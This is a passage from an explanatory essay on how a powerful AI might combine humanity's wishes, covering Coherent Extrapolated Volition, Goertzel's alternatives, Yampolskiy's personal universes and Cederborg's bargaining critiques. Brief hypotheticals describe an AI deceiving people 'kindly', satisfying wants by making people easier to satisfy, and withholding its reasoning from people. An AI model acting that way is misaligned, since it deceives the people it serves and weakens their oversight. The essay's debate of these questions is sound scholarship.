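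Korinek and Balwit think social alignment will generally need outside intervention through laws, social norms, markets and system design. This includes holding developers and operators to existing rules and writing new rules that apply to AI systems directly. If those rules were good enough, an assistant that obeyed its user within them might serve everyone else tolerably well. Until then, such an assistant can do things that are legal but that other people wouldn't accept.

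The gap is smallest where the people affected can refuse. Ben can decline to go to the coast, and the man buying the car can look at another one, so a loyal assistant has to offer them something they will accept. This gives them some protection, though bargaining power still affects what they get. People who never joined Mark's network have no account to close, but they still have to live with the politics it produces. Korinek and Balwit use welfare economics to describe an ideal system that would weigh everybody's interests, but they think it is unattainable in practice. They would settle for a partial ranking of outcomes, which leaves open the comparisons that society's preferences can't settle.

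## How would Coherent Extrapolated Volition combine everyone's wishes?

Nobody could opt out of the effects of an AI powerful enough to remake the world. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal applies only once somebody has solved the technical problem of making an AI reliably pursue a chosen aim. He thought this problem was harder than choosing the aim, and worried that people would neglect it because arguing about the aim is more fun.

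### One sentence in eight phrases

Yudkowsky puts the proposal into a single sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains it phrase by phrase.

| Phrase | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| "if we knew more" | Correct mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the diamond |
| "thought faster" | Give people more time and ability to think. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week, prefer a plan with three ropes and a teddy bear |
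| "were more the people we wished we were" | Strengthen the traits people want to have and weaken those they would rather lose, such as Fred's hatred of Steve |
| "had grown up farther together" | Include how people would change each other |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions it hasn't made yet |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Act where people's wishes support each other |
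| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Ignore any desire that a person wouldn't want counted |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that |

Wishes can cohere, meaning that people agree with each other, without converging on an outcome the AI can predict. Suppose humanity is equally likely to grow into a civilization where everyone wants to stay on Earth or one where everyone wants to leave. People agree in both cases, but the AI can't tell which case will come about, so it should keep both possible. Wishes can also converge without cohering, if the AI can confidently predict that half of humanity will always want to stay and half will always want to leave.

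Making people more like the people they wish they were can make their wishes easier or harder to predict. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would certainly move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may also have left hundreds of smaller decisions open.

One reader asked Yudkowsky whether the AI should follow the vision of a few unusually wise people instead of extrapolating everybody. He replied that the AI has no way to recognise wisdom except through people's judgement of it. It could first work out what people would mean by "wise" if they knew more and thought faster, then what people wiser in that sense would mean by it, and so on, keeping track of how far it had moved from anyone alive today. He disliked the idea of giving wise people extra votes. If humanity's best people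 aren't good enough, the AI has to extrapolate them too, so it may as well extrapolate everyone.

In *Re: Collective Volition*, a mailing list message, Yudkowsky (2004) adds that the AI should estimate what extrapolated humanity would decide, not only what it would want. An AI with the separate goal of satisfying human wants could meet that goal by making people easier to satisfy, much as the pill made Fred happy with an empty box. People also make choices that don't fit neatly on a scale of wants, such as whether to look for the best option or settle for a good one. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI's decisions, including those about its own code, to be its best estimate of what humanity would decide, rather than plans of its own made after consulting a record of human wishes.

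### How much agreement is enough?

Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are predictable and consistent and don't meet strong opposition. It increases when more people agree, and when they feel more strongly or have a more settled philosophy behind the wish. It decreases when more people disagree, though muddled disagreement counts for less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

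Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a simple one shows how this could happen. Suppose each person's wish counts for its strength multiplied by its clarity. If 60 people in 100 share a wish with strength 1 and clarity 0.5, their side scores 30. If 10 people oppose it with strength 5 and clarity 0.9, they score 45 and win, provided the other 30 don't care. Any such formula needs a common scale for strength of feeling, which was already hard to find for Ann and Ben. It would also favour people who feel strongly about everything. On Arbital, Yudkowsky later suggested borrowing from Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each delegate has limited influence and can use more of it on the questions that matter most to them.

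The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. Ruling out 1% of humanity's possible futures leaves 99% open, but steering humanity into a particular 1% closes off all the others. The narrower the future, the more agreement Yudkowsky would require to bring it about, and the less he would require to avoid it. He would also give warnings from humanity's distant future selves more weight than their instructions, as with the cheesecakes.

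This caution can do harm. Someone with a disease that the AI could cure may die while the AI waits for wider agreement. It also isn't obvious whether curing the disease counts as preventing a death or as making a recovery happen, so the AI would need some way to measure how much each action limits what can happen later.

Where people don't agree, the AI should hold back. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, however much they learned, but they would probably still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings. Yudkowsky, quoted in a wiki entry on CEV, explains that "coherent" is an instruction to act only on the parts of people's wishes that fit together, and to keep acceptable alternatives open elsewhere, rather than a prediction that the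 wishes will fit together.

Yudkowsky thinks the programmers mustn't force an answer. Humanity might not want anything in the required sense, and he would rather find that out than change the question until an answer appeared. He would allow the AI a small search, varying how far it extrapolates and trying two orders for the steps. It should stop at the first version that works well enough instead of looking for the one that produces the most agreement. If people's wishes are still too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should leave the problem unsolved and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

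Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from the AI and would want to do the rest of humanity's work themselves. A rough extrapolation might be enough for that. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would support some measure under a perfect extrapolation, without knowing how any particular person would vote. The experiments on predicting people's answers give this some support, since the models predicted average answers much better than differences between individuals. But those experiments tested predictions of what people think now, and an AI could be just as wrong about the average person's extrapolated wishes as about Fred's.

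Control would gradually pass back to people. Yudkowsky objected to direct voting because people often vote for things they would regret if they knew more. As they learned, their votes would come closer to their extrapolated wishes, until the AI could follow the votes. In the meantime, he didn't think anyone should treat the AI's conclusions as morally authoritative or change their own opinions to match. He guessed that the AI would do harm by arguing with people or showing them its reasoning, because they might stop developing their own philosophies. This conflicts with the view that a helper should explain itself, since people need to see its reasoning to point out where it went wrong.

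### The first procedure and the world that follows

Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky noticed that he had confused what he calls an initial dynamic with a "Nice Place to Live". The initial dynamic is the first procedure the AI runs, which has to find out what procedure humanity would prefer. A Nice Place to Live is a world that an AI following humanity's extrapolated wishes might look after. A feature that would be good in such a world can be bad in the initial dynamic.

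He thought a pleasant world would have a few background rules, simple enough for people to learn and use, and that the AI wouldn't arrange every detail of anyone's life. These rules would work more like laws of nature than like legislation. One present background rule, which he would like to change, is that people grow old, weaken and die. But he kept all such ideas out of the first procedure because they are guesses, make the procedure more complicated, and matter only if people want to live in that kind of world. It is also harder to remove a rule that programmers have built in than to add one later.

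For the same reason, Yudkowsky withdrew his rules about coherence and influence from the first procedure. In an established world, these rules protect people from sudden changes that many of them oppose. But when people are choosing the rules, these protections tend to preserve whatever the programmers wrote first. Suppose 75% of extrapolated humanity would replace the procedure with a better one and 25% would keep it. If opposition counts for more than support, the old procedure may survive. If the two sides have to compromise, the new procedure will probably still require compromise, because removing that requirement would take another compromise. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a strong enough win to be able to change everything at once, though he didn't say how strong. He would keep the coherence and influence rules in the first procedure only if they didn't interfere with such a change.

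The example of the 60% and the 10% therefore belongs to a part of the proposal that Yudkowsky had already demoted when he published it. This matters to anyone who likes CEV on the grounds that a determined minority could stop a careless majority. On Arbital he again presents this protection as an advantage, but he doesn't explain how that fits with his reasons for withdrawing it.

Yudkowsky argues against simply giving the AI good values instead, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives. If programmers transferred ten of them perfectly, the AI would still ignore the others, and might for instance keep people safe by taking away their freedom. Nobody can be sure of having chosen the right ten, either. He compares the problem to asking the ancient Greeks to program an AI, since they might have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle.

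Yudkowsky also imagines al-Qaeda members who are clever enough to build such an AI and humble enough to fear getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give him, an atheist American Jew, if he were building it instead. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They could advise him not to trust his present opinions, and to extrapolate the volition of everyone in the world, including his own. Yudkowsky could give them the same advice, so he thinks both sides should follow it.

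This argument won't persuade people who are certain they are right. Even humble programmers could still fight over how far to extrapolate, which they have to decide. Yudkowsky supposes that the terrorists would want to go far enough for everybody to see the truth of Islam. He also accepts that different first procedures could lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and says he wouldn't mind as long as the result was good. But if the first procedure had a subtle bias, the extrapolated version of humanity might share that bias and see nothing to correct.

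### Why not give each person their own wish?

An AI could extrapolate each person's volition separately and give them what they would want, within some share of the world. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a reasonable place to end up but a bad place to start. The AI would need rules about where each person's share ends, who counts as a person, and what people may do to each other. If it answers only to individual wishes, nobody can change those rules, and the programmers' first attempt at them lasts forever. He therefore calls the individual option a "one-way hatch". If people begin by deciding together, they can still choose to give each individual control of their own life.

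Babies are his hardest example. A six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult human, because it has no idea what that is. If the AI extrapolated only the baby's own mind, it might grow into something very strange, and its parents would have no say. He admits that a later civilization might consider this fine. By starting with a collective procedure, the programmers let that civilization decide what to do about babies and whether chimpanzees should become citizens.

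The switch to individual decisions isn't quite as irreversible as Yudkowsky makes it sound. People could go back to deciding things together if everyone agreed, so the switch becomes permanent only when somebody refuses. A collective can also make permanent decisions, and Yudkowsky himself expects that humanity might adopt a bill of rights that no later generation could repeal. His argument does show that the individual option needs rules agreed by somebody, and that it is risky to let a few programmers write them for all time.

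Yampolskiy's *Personal Universes* (2019) makes the strongest version of the individual proposal. It divides the problem into learning what each person values, merging those values, and building an AI that acts on them. Yampolskiy thinks the merging may be impossible without sacrificing somebody, so he would skip it. The AI would instead give each person a realistic simulated world that adjusts itself to their own extrapolated wishes. They could be a king, a slave or a villain there, and undo anything they regretted. The other inhabitants could be characters with no experiences of their own. If an AI running one of these worlds failed, the damage would stay inside that world.

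Ann could then have her beach and Ben his mountains. With all the facts, each scores their favourite at 9, for a total of 18, compared with 16 for the lake. But Ann wanted a week with Ben, and a simulated Ben who adores the beach isn't him. Yampolskiy suggests that people might prefer to forget they are in a simulation, which would spare Ann the disappointment, as the pill spared Fred. Ann and Ben would also never have discovered in separate worlds that they both wanted to visit Ben's father, which scored 19.

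Yampolskiy allows people to share a world if they accept a common set of values, and he gives them a "divorce" option in case it goes badly. But the AI would still have to combine the wishes of the people in each shared world. It would also have to divide computing power among all the worlds and stop people from sabotaging each other's. Yampolskiy acknowledges these problems and leaves the system's security to future work. Personal universes might make most joint decisions unnecessary, but people would still have to agree on the rules for the machine that runs them. If the idea is as attractive as he thinks, people who started with a collective procedure could use it to choose personal universes.

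### Could some rights be beyond any vote?

In an exchange that Yudkowsky includes in the paper, an early reader worries that CEV could coerce individuals, because a collective decision can go against a person's most basic rights. Yudkowsky asks whether the reader would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over people who don't share it. The reader wants the minority to have that power only over themselves. Yudkowsky answers that this would already be an individual procedure, with all its rules fixed in advance. When the reader says that libertarians don't impose their views on anybody, Yudkowsky replies that choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf is also an imposition.

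Neither persuades the other, but Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. He expects humanity to adopt a bill of rights as soon as it can, and to say afterwards that nobody should have put those rights to a vote. He won't write the list himself, though, because he thinks he would get at least three rights in ten wrong.

Yudkowsky's case depends on being able to correct mistakes. If the first procedure gives individuals too little protection, extrapolated humanity can add more, whereas a right that the programmers misunderstood might stay misunderstood forever. The weakness is that the correction has to come from the majority, which is what the libertarian fears. Yudkowsky's remaining safeguard is a person with an off switch, who could reject the result but not edit it.

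Other writers would limit CEV in advance. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses it as a form of "indirect normativity", in which programmers give an AI a way of working out its goal instead of the goal itself. He considers a variant in which the AI carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes only by morally permissible means, and works out for itself what morality permits. This would protect the libertarian's rights if they are real moral rights and the AI can discover them. If there are no facts about what morality permits, it is unclear what the condition would do.

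*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a simpler limit, a floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules that every AI would have to meet. It argues that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. It describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because even the idealized standard depends on what people would want. An AI has to be accurate and competent to extrapolate anyone's wishes, and people can check both today. But the honesty requirement could conflict with CEV. If an AI following CEV concluded that idealized humanity would approve of some kindly deception, it would deceive people, which the floor would forbid.

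Yudkowsky's worry about getting rights wrong applies to this floor too, since there may be lies that everyone would be glad of. But there is a special reason to include honesty on the list: people whom the AI deceives would find it hard to discover that it had extrapolated their wishes badly.

### Staying closer to what people want now

Goertzel would work from people's present wishes. In a 2010 blog post, he explains his distrust of extrapolation by rewriting the story of Fred and Steve as a love story. Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is clever and sexy. The AI looks into his mind and finds that she reminds him of his mother, and that a wiser Fred would be disgusted by the match. It concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include marrying Susie. Most readers are happy for the AI to discount a wish to murder someone, but few would want it to call off their wedding on the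 same kind of evidence. Goertzel adds that discovering such things for himself is part of what makes Fred a person, so an AI that acts on them before he does takes something away from him even if it is right.

Under his alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, the AI would look for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four counts:

- it is logically consistent;
- it is compact, with no more detail than it needs;
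- it is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold;
- evidence supports its beliefs.

For Ann and Ben, the evidence would include the heatwave, which conflicts with their hope of a pleasant week in the city. Goertzel would allow that kind of correction but wouldn't let facts override people's attitudes in every case, because it is hard to predict how someone would respond to learning they had been wrong.

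He has a technical reason for preferring to search near people's present views. When he used a reasoning program to repair an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time, the result was sometimes very far from the original set, even though there was a consistent set close to it. Extrapolating people step by step might lead just as far astray. He says this is only an analogy, and a person who learns something important may be right to end up far from their old opinions.

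The method leaves many choices open, including how to average people's views and how to weigh the four counts. Suppose one candidate set scores 0.9 for similarity and 0.5 for consistency, another scores 0.6 and 0.9, and they tie on the other two counts. With equal weights the second wins by 1.5 to 1.4, but if similarity counts double, the first wins by 2.3 to 2.1. This doesn't bother Goertzel, who suspects that CEV would involve just as many choices if anyone described it as precisely. His method is simple enough to try on small artificial agents. He admits that it would probably keep more of humanity's bad qualities than CEV would. He suggests using the views people hold when they are calm and reflective, which would leave out Fred's rage but perhaps not a prejudice he holds calmly.

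Goertzel later developed a second alternative, Coherent Blended Volition, in which people do the extrapolating and combining themselves. Groups who disagree would explore possible futures together in detail, as opponents did in talks that helped to end apartheid in South Africa, and software would help them. They would look for a new plan in which everyone recognises enough of what they care about. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, takes up the idea and stresses that blending isn't averaging. Tang expects extrapolation to drive people further apart, and would rather help them find arrangements under which they can "live and let live".

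Blending has an advantage over the other two methods: the people involved agree to the result. The Habermas Machine and the weekend in Dallas suggest that structured discussion can bring people's views closer together, at least for a while. But nobody has tried such discussion with all of humanity, and it can't show what people would think after learning things that nobody yet knows.

### Yudkowsky's later advice

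On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends CEV mainly as a way of not being a jerk. People who control an extremely powerful AI might love volcano lairs and give one to everybody. That wouldn't be selfish, but they would be jerks to everyone who doesn't want a lair. They would also be jerks if they let people hurt themselves by granting their literal wishes, or if they extrapolated only their friends' volitions. He thinks that anyone who tries to help everybody the way they would help two people who want different juices will end up with something like CEV.

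A commenter doubts that this spirit leads to a single answer. Someone who became dictator of the world and didn't want to be a jerk might divide all wealth equally or leave it where it is, and people could justifiably object to either. The standard does seem more useful for ruling out bad plans than for choosing between decent ones.

Yudkowsky also argues that people can agree on a method before they know its result. He imagines two physicists, Millikan, who thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan, who thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into an AI, and both would reject a figure halfway between, but both might let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, people with opposing moral views might all accept CEV before anyone knows whose views it will favour.

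The comparison is imperfect, because an electron has a mass whatever physicists think, and Yudkowsky concedes that people may not all be asking the same moral question. Their agreement on CEV could also be spurious, like the agreement about the bridge, if each of them backs it believing it will prove them right. The agreement would be more solid if they still preferred CEV to a fight over who controls the AI, even when they expected to lose some arguments.

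He no longer recommends CEV for a first attempt, because it would give the AI an open-ended mission and it refers to itself in complicated ways. Even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define, so the AI would first have to learn what people mean by their instructions. He would begin with an AI that carries out a limited task to remove the immediate danger from other AI projects. People would agree in advance to use a second AI for CEV after that. In 2023, after accepting a criticism of one way to bargain between people's extrapolated wishes, he added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", however long they thought about it.

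In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the book's online supplement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions CEV as a proposal that tries to be fair to everybody and doesn't reward whoever finishes first. The article says people will probably argue endlessly about the principles and trade-offs involved, and it urges anyone discussing what humanity should do with superintelligence to avoid ideas that would encourage a race to build it.

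Some recent work on AI values has moved away from the idea of a single final answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner, but doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It proposes improving how present systems serve many people with different goals. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* also finds CEV's assumptions about convergence rather strong. Yudkowsky didn't assume complete agreement, but CEV would achieve very little if people agreed on almost nothing.

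Much of the discussion in 2026 has been about a single person's extrapolated wishes. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (habryka, 2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that rulers do many terrible things to stay in power, and that most would probably want a world full of flourishing people if they no longer had to do such things and had learned and reflected a great deal. One commenter thinks that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and would rather see humanity go extinct than have Putin control such an AI. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) takes the opposite view from habryka's, although a commenter there guesses that only about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure.

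Even habryka wants an AI to represent people broadly. If whoever won the race to build AI could put their own wishes into effect, every competitor would have a reason to build it faster and take more risks with other people's lives. An agreement to extrapolate everyone's volition would remove much of that incentive, whether or not the winner's own wishes would have turned out well.

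## Would everyone's extrapolated wishes agree, and who loses if they do not?

What each person gets from CEV depends on how much the extrapolated wishes of eight billion people overlap, and on what the AI does where they don't.

### Why people might come to agree, and why they might not

Many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact. Two parents who quarrel about a vaccine may both want healthy children, and one of them would change sides after learning what the vaccine does. Extrapolation removes that kind of quarrel. Other conflicts come from scarcity, which a very capable AI could reduce. Somebody who already has all the houses and holidays they can use may be left caring about how other people are doing. People also have similar bodies, genes and brains, which may make their extrapolated wishes more alike. And if there are moral facts, careful thinkers who start with very different views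 might all discover them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this is enough. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), he starts from Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile, so an AI that had nearly all of them could still ruin the future. If it lacked only our dislike of boredom, it might replay one perfect experience for ever. A slightly wrong goal can work well for ordinary choices, because it leads to much the same decisions as the right goal. But a powerful AI searches among extreme choices, where the two goals may lead to completely different decisions.

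Carlsmith asks why the same shouldn't be true of two people. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a simulation. If they still thought so after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they would be about as dangerous in charge of the universe as a machine that makes paperclips.

He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, a passenger can take any train line because they all go the same way. Further on, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. But if each group followed its principles to their limits, Alexander suggests, utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, religious believers might fill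 it with people singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes, and those who live by strict rules would have to become libertarians. Even two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which pleasure is best.

Reflection may not bring people's values into agreement. A person with a false belief about the weather gets wet and learns something, but nothing comparable happens to a person who reasons their way to strange values. Yudkowsky uses this point to explain why an AI's goals could drift anywhere, and Carlsmith sees no reason to apply it only to AI. Carlsmith calls the claim that humans would agree on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

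Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would lead each person to trust nobody else with the future, and then to distrust their own later self, who might have read a book or fallen in love. Carlsmith offers this as a reason to examine the assumptions, and thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip machine. One reader, in a reply that appears with *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* on LessWrong, objects that the argument proves too much. If it were bad for you to share the world with people whose values differ from yours, ordinary population growth would be bad for you, and you should prefer an Earth with 800 million people to one with 8 billion, which hardly anyone does. Nobody on today's Earth has complete control, so people with different values can trade with each other and keep out of each other's way. The reply makes Carlsmith's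 worry seem to be more about any one person being in charge than about other people in general.

Nobody has evidence about what people would want after centuries of thought. The views of the Americans who spent a weekend deliberating in Dallas moved closer together and then mostly moved back, but they were discussing immigration and taxes rather than humanity's long-term future. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers two routes to a very good future. In the first, most people come to hold the right moral view and act on it. In the second, only some do, or they care about it only partly, and they trade with everyone else. The essay considers the second route more likely. If that is right, what CEV produces will depend heavily on how it handles bargaining.

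### How much would the AI do if it acted only on agreement?

Yudkowsky argues that people don't need to agree about everything, because CEV acts only where their wishes agree. Arbital argues that there must be some way to help a large group of people, since one could at least give the starving ones pizza with a topping they like. If a method of extrapolation found that people had no shared wish to avoid being killed, Yudkowsky would suspect the method. But repeatedly fixing the method until its results look acceptable is risky, because the version that finally passed would probably still have flaws that nobody had detected.

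Even a narrow agreement could be valuable if it covered preventing extinction, curing most diseases and feeding everyone. But the agreement can't be unanimous. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of strongly opposing a cure for ageing, even after extrapolation. Among 8 billion people, there would be about 8,000 opponents. The AI would have to either let them block the cure, so that everyone else grows old, or go ahead against their extrapolated wishes.

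An AI can let each person choose their own pizza topping, but some decisions have only one answer for everybody. The law either allows people to create conscious digital servants or it doesn't, and an AI that stays out has in effect allowed it. If the AI doesn't divide up the resources of other solar systems, whoever gets there first will take them. The people who lose from inaction may be the ones who most needed the AI to act, so CEV needs a way to settle disagreements as well as find agreement.

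### How one per cent could take nearly everything

In the parliament that Yudkowsky borrowed from Bostrom, people's delegates bargain and then vote. While they bargain, they must act as if one vote, drawn at random, would decide everything. No draw takes place, but the rule is meant to make majorities listen to minorities.

Ann and Ben's original scores show why this seems attractive. If a random draw decided which of them chose the trip, Ann would choose Coast and Ben would choose Mountains. Each would have an even chance of a 10 or a 2, which averages 6. Both would rather settle on City, which each scores at 7. With three travellers, two who wanted the coast couldn't ignore the third, because he would have a one-in-three chance of choosing for them all.

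Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found the flaw. Suppose a tiny group of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. They sincerely want this, and their delegates will vote for it unless they get a better offer. The heretics' delegates must act as if that vote might be drawn at random, so they will agree to a certain but lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the greater one, and the fanatics can demand more when the punishment they want is worse.

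Yudkowsky worked through an example on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves, which is worth −100 to each of the others. The remaining 99% would create a heaven worth +1, and a world where they get nothing is worth 0. For someone in the 99%, the random draw is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

That outcome is slightly worse than nothing for the other 99%, so they would accept a deal that gives them nothing. The 1% can therefore demand that all the world's resources go to whatever they like, in exchange for not creating hell.

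If a share *p* of the population would create a hell worth −*h* to everyone else, the draw is worth 1 − *p*(1 + *h*) to them.

| Share who would create hell | How bad it is for the others | What the draw is worth to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −100 | 0.899 |
| 0.1% | −1,000 | −0.001 |
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 |
| 1% | −10,000 | −99.01 |

In the last row, the others would accept almost any world better than −99, so they could accept Cederborg's lesser punishment. A single person among 8 billion could push everyone else's baseline below zero by wanting something about 8 billion times as bad as heaven is good. A very capable AI might be able to arrange that.

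These figures show how much people would give up if they had to, but the deal they reach also depends on the bargaining rule. Suppose the 1% would be as happy to control all the resources as to create hell, and value any share of the resources in proportion to its size. If the two sides bargain as blocs under Nash's rule, the 1% end up with 51% of the resources. If 100 people, one of them a fanatic, bargain separately under the same rule, the fanatic gets 2%. In both cases the fanatics would get 1% if they had no wish to hurt anybody, so their hatred gains them resources, but not all of them.

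Setting the fallbacks at what each side would do if nobody made threats doesn't help here, though it could solve a similar problem for two friends planning a holiday. The fanatics would create hell if they were in charge, whether or not it got them a better deal, so they aren't making a threat.

Bostrom originally designed the parliament to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Cederborg points out that plenty of people want to hurt other people, a problem that rarely arises between moral theories. One reader of his post thought a smaller example would have been clearer, such as five people sharing out cake and spankings when one of them is a sadist.

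In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that the criticism was more than enough reason not to bargain from a random draw. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably clever enough to build CEV. He had told vegans that, because of the parliament, they needn't seize control of the AI to protect animals. He had argued that few people would get much out of hurting animals in a world of plenty, so a small group who strongly objected could stop it. But the same rule also gives influence to people who care intensely about inflicting cruelty.

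### Majorities, spikes and vetoes

If the delegates voted normally instead of using the random draw, a majority could still impose terrible harm on a minority for a tiny gain. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) considers any AI that picks the option that would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote. Suppose 51 people in 100 agree about everything, and each would be 0.1 points happier if the AI tormented the other 49, who would lose 100 points each. The 51 would win every vote, even though they would gain only 5.1 points in total and the others would lose 4,900. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little wouldn't risk a civil war over it, but an AI that can oppress people without effort or risk removes that deterrent.

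Adding up scores would protect the 49, since 4,900 is more than 5.1. But the scores need a common scale, and some ways of creating one give enormous power to people with unusual preferences. One such method rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Cederborg's example is Bob, who gives the top score to exactly one option and the bottom score to every other.

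Suppose there are a million options, and Bob scores his favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. The standard deviation of his scores (the square root of the variance) is about 0.001, so rescaling it to 1 multiplies his scores by about 1,000. Someone who scores half the options at 1 and half at 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so rescaling only doubles their scores. If Bob's favourite is chosen over an option that these people scored at 1, he gains about 1,000 points and each of them who scored his favourite at 0 loses 2, so he can outvote 499 of them.

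Bob's influence grows with the square root of the number of options, so he would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options to outvote 8 billion people. The number of options can exceed that because the AI can also choose what kind of AI should succeed it. Cederborg considers successors that give each person's delegate anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates produces about 10⁴⁰ different successors, so Bob would win easily.

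The example depends on the choice of scale. On a 0-to-1 scale, Bob could never gain more than one point, so he wouldn't get the world. That scale has its own faults, such as the way an unwanted caravan park changed Ann and Ben's holiday.

Another fix keeps the random draw but lets delegates propose only Pareto improvements, meaning changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. This rules out hell, and it can work well in a small group. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic share a machine that can make twenty cakes. The fanatic dislikes each cake a heretic gets exactly as much as he enjoys one of his own. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he is better off by 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic by 1.

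Cederborg thinks that with billions of people, anything the AI does, including nothing, would make somebody worse off. It takes only one fanatic who considers any AI that spares heretics worse than no AI, whatever else it offers, and one heretic who objects to punishment. Extrapolation might change the fanatic's mind, since he may be wrong about God or about what heretics do. But it would have to change every such person's mind, and programmers who adjusted the method until it did would be choosing the answer themselves.

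### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg concludes from these cases that helping a group is a different kind of thing from helping a person, and that people who like CEV tend to overlook the difference.

He compares a group and its members to a person and their cells. Suppose Gregg wants to move his mind into a computer and doesn't want to leave a living body behind. An AI that does what Gregg wants will kill all his cells, and nobody would say it had misunderstood him. Similarly, an AI that does what a group wants may harm every member of it. But Gregg exists before anybody extrapolates his wishes, and he can object to a bad account of them. A group of billions has no wishes until somebody picks a rule for combining its members' wishes. Each rule produces a different "will of humanity", and there is no independent one to check the rule against.

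The comparison leaves out that people, unlike cells, want things and can judge a rule by how it treats them. Some groups also have a will that no outsider invented. On Gilbert's account, Marta and José share the goal of reaching the bank because each openly agreed to it. But humanity has never agreed to anything in that way, so Cederborg's point holds for CEV even if it doesn't hold for Marta and José.

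To show that the conflict can't be avoided, he tells a story about Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants the AI to alter Dave so that he stops. They all feel equally strongly, nobody has any view about personal freedom, and they disagree about nothing else. No AI can both do what the group wants, which requires changing Dave, and give Dave a real say over wishes about himself, which requires leaving him alone.

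This proves that the two aims can conflict. But real people have views about personal freedom, and many would let Dave crack his knuckles even if the noise annoyed them. An AI that followed humanity's wishes might therefore give everyone the protection Cederborg wants. He objects that Dave would have this protection only as long as everyone else wanted him to.

Cederborg's remedy is to limit which wishes count. The AI ignores a wish about Steve unless the wish shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics' wish for hell fails both tests. If the worst outcome they can hope for is a world that gives the others nothing, the random draw is worth 0.99 to everyone else, and the fanatics can no longer demand much.

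Harsanyi excluded hostile wishes too, but Cederborg's rule also excludes wishes that are merely meddlesome, and it leaves most of the decision to the person concerned. Its exception for wishes about a person's well-being is a weak point. Ann's wish to send Ben to the seaside for his chest would count, although he doesn't want to go. Dave's neighbours could get their wishes counted by saying they were worried about his joints. Some fanatics sincerely believe that punishment saves souls, so the AI would need its own view of well-being.

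It is also hard to say which wishes are about Steve. A neighbour's wish for a quiet street is about her own evenings, but if Steve plays the drums, it is also about him. In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses the same difficulty in terms of "meddling preferences", which concern what other people do with what is properly theirs. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on paperclips and stack boxes of them in their garages. Most people in a liberal society would leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors, but wouldn't let a parent torture a child behind closed blinds. So some interference is right, and somebody has to decide how much. Carlsmith admits that nobody has settled questions such as whether wild animals own their territory, or when a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor people who prefer staples.

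Carlsmith doesn't want an AI to simply carry out everyone's preferences, partly because some are sadistic. He thinks a decent agent gives other people's wishes some weight of their own, helps when doing so requires little sacrifice, and respects certain boundaries even when it is strong enough to ignore them. This resembles Cederborg's remedy, but it describes good character rather than giving a rule for combining wishes.

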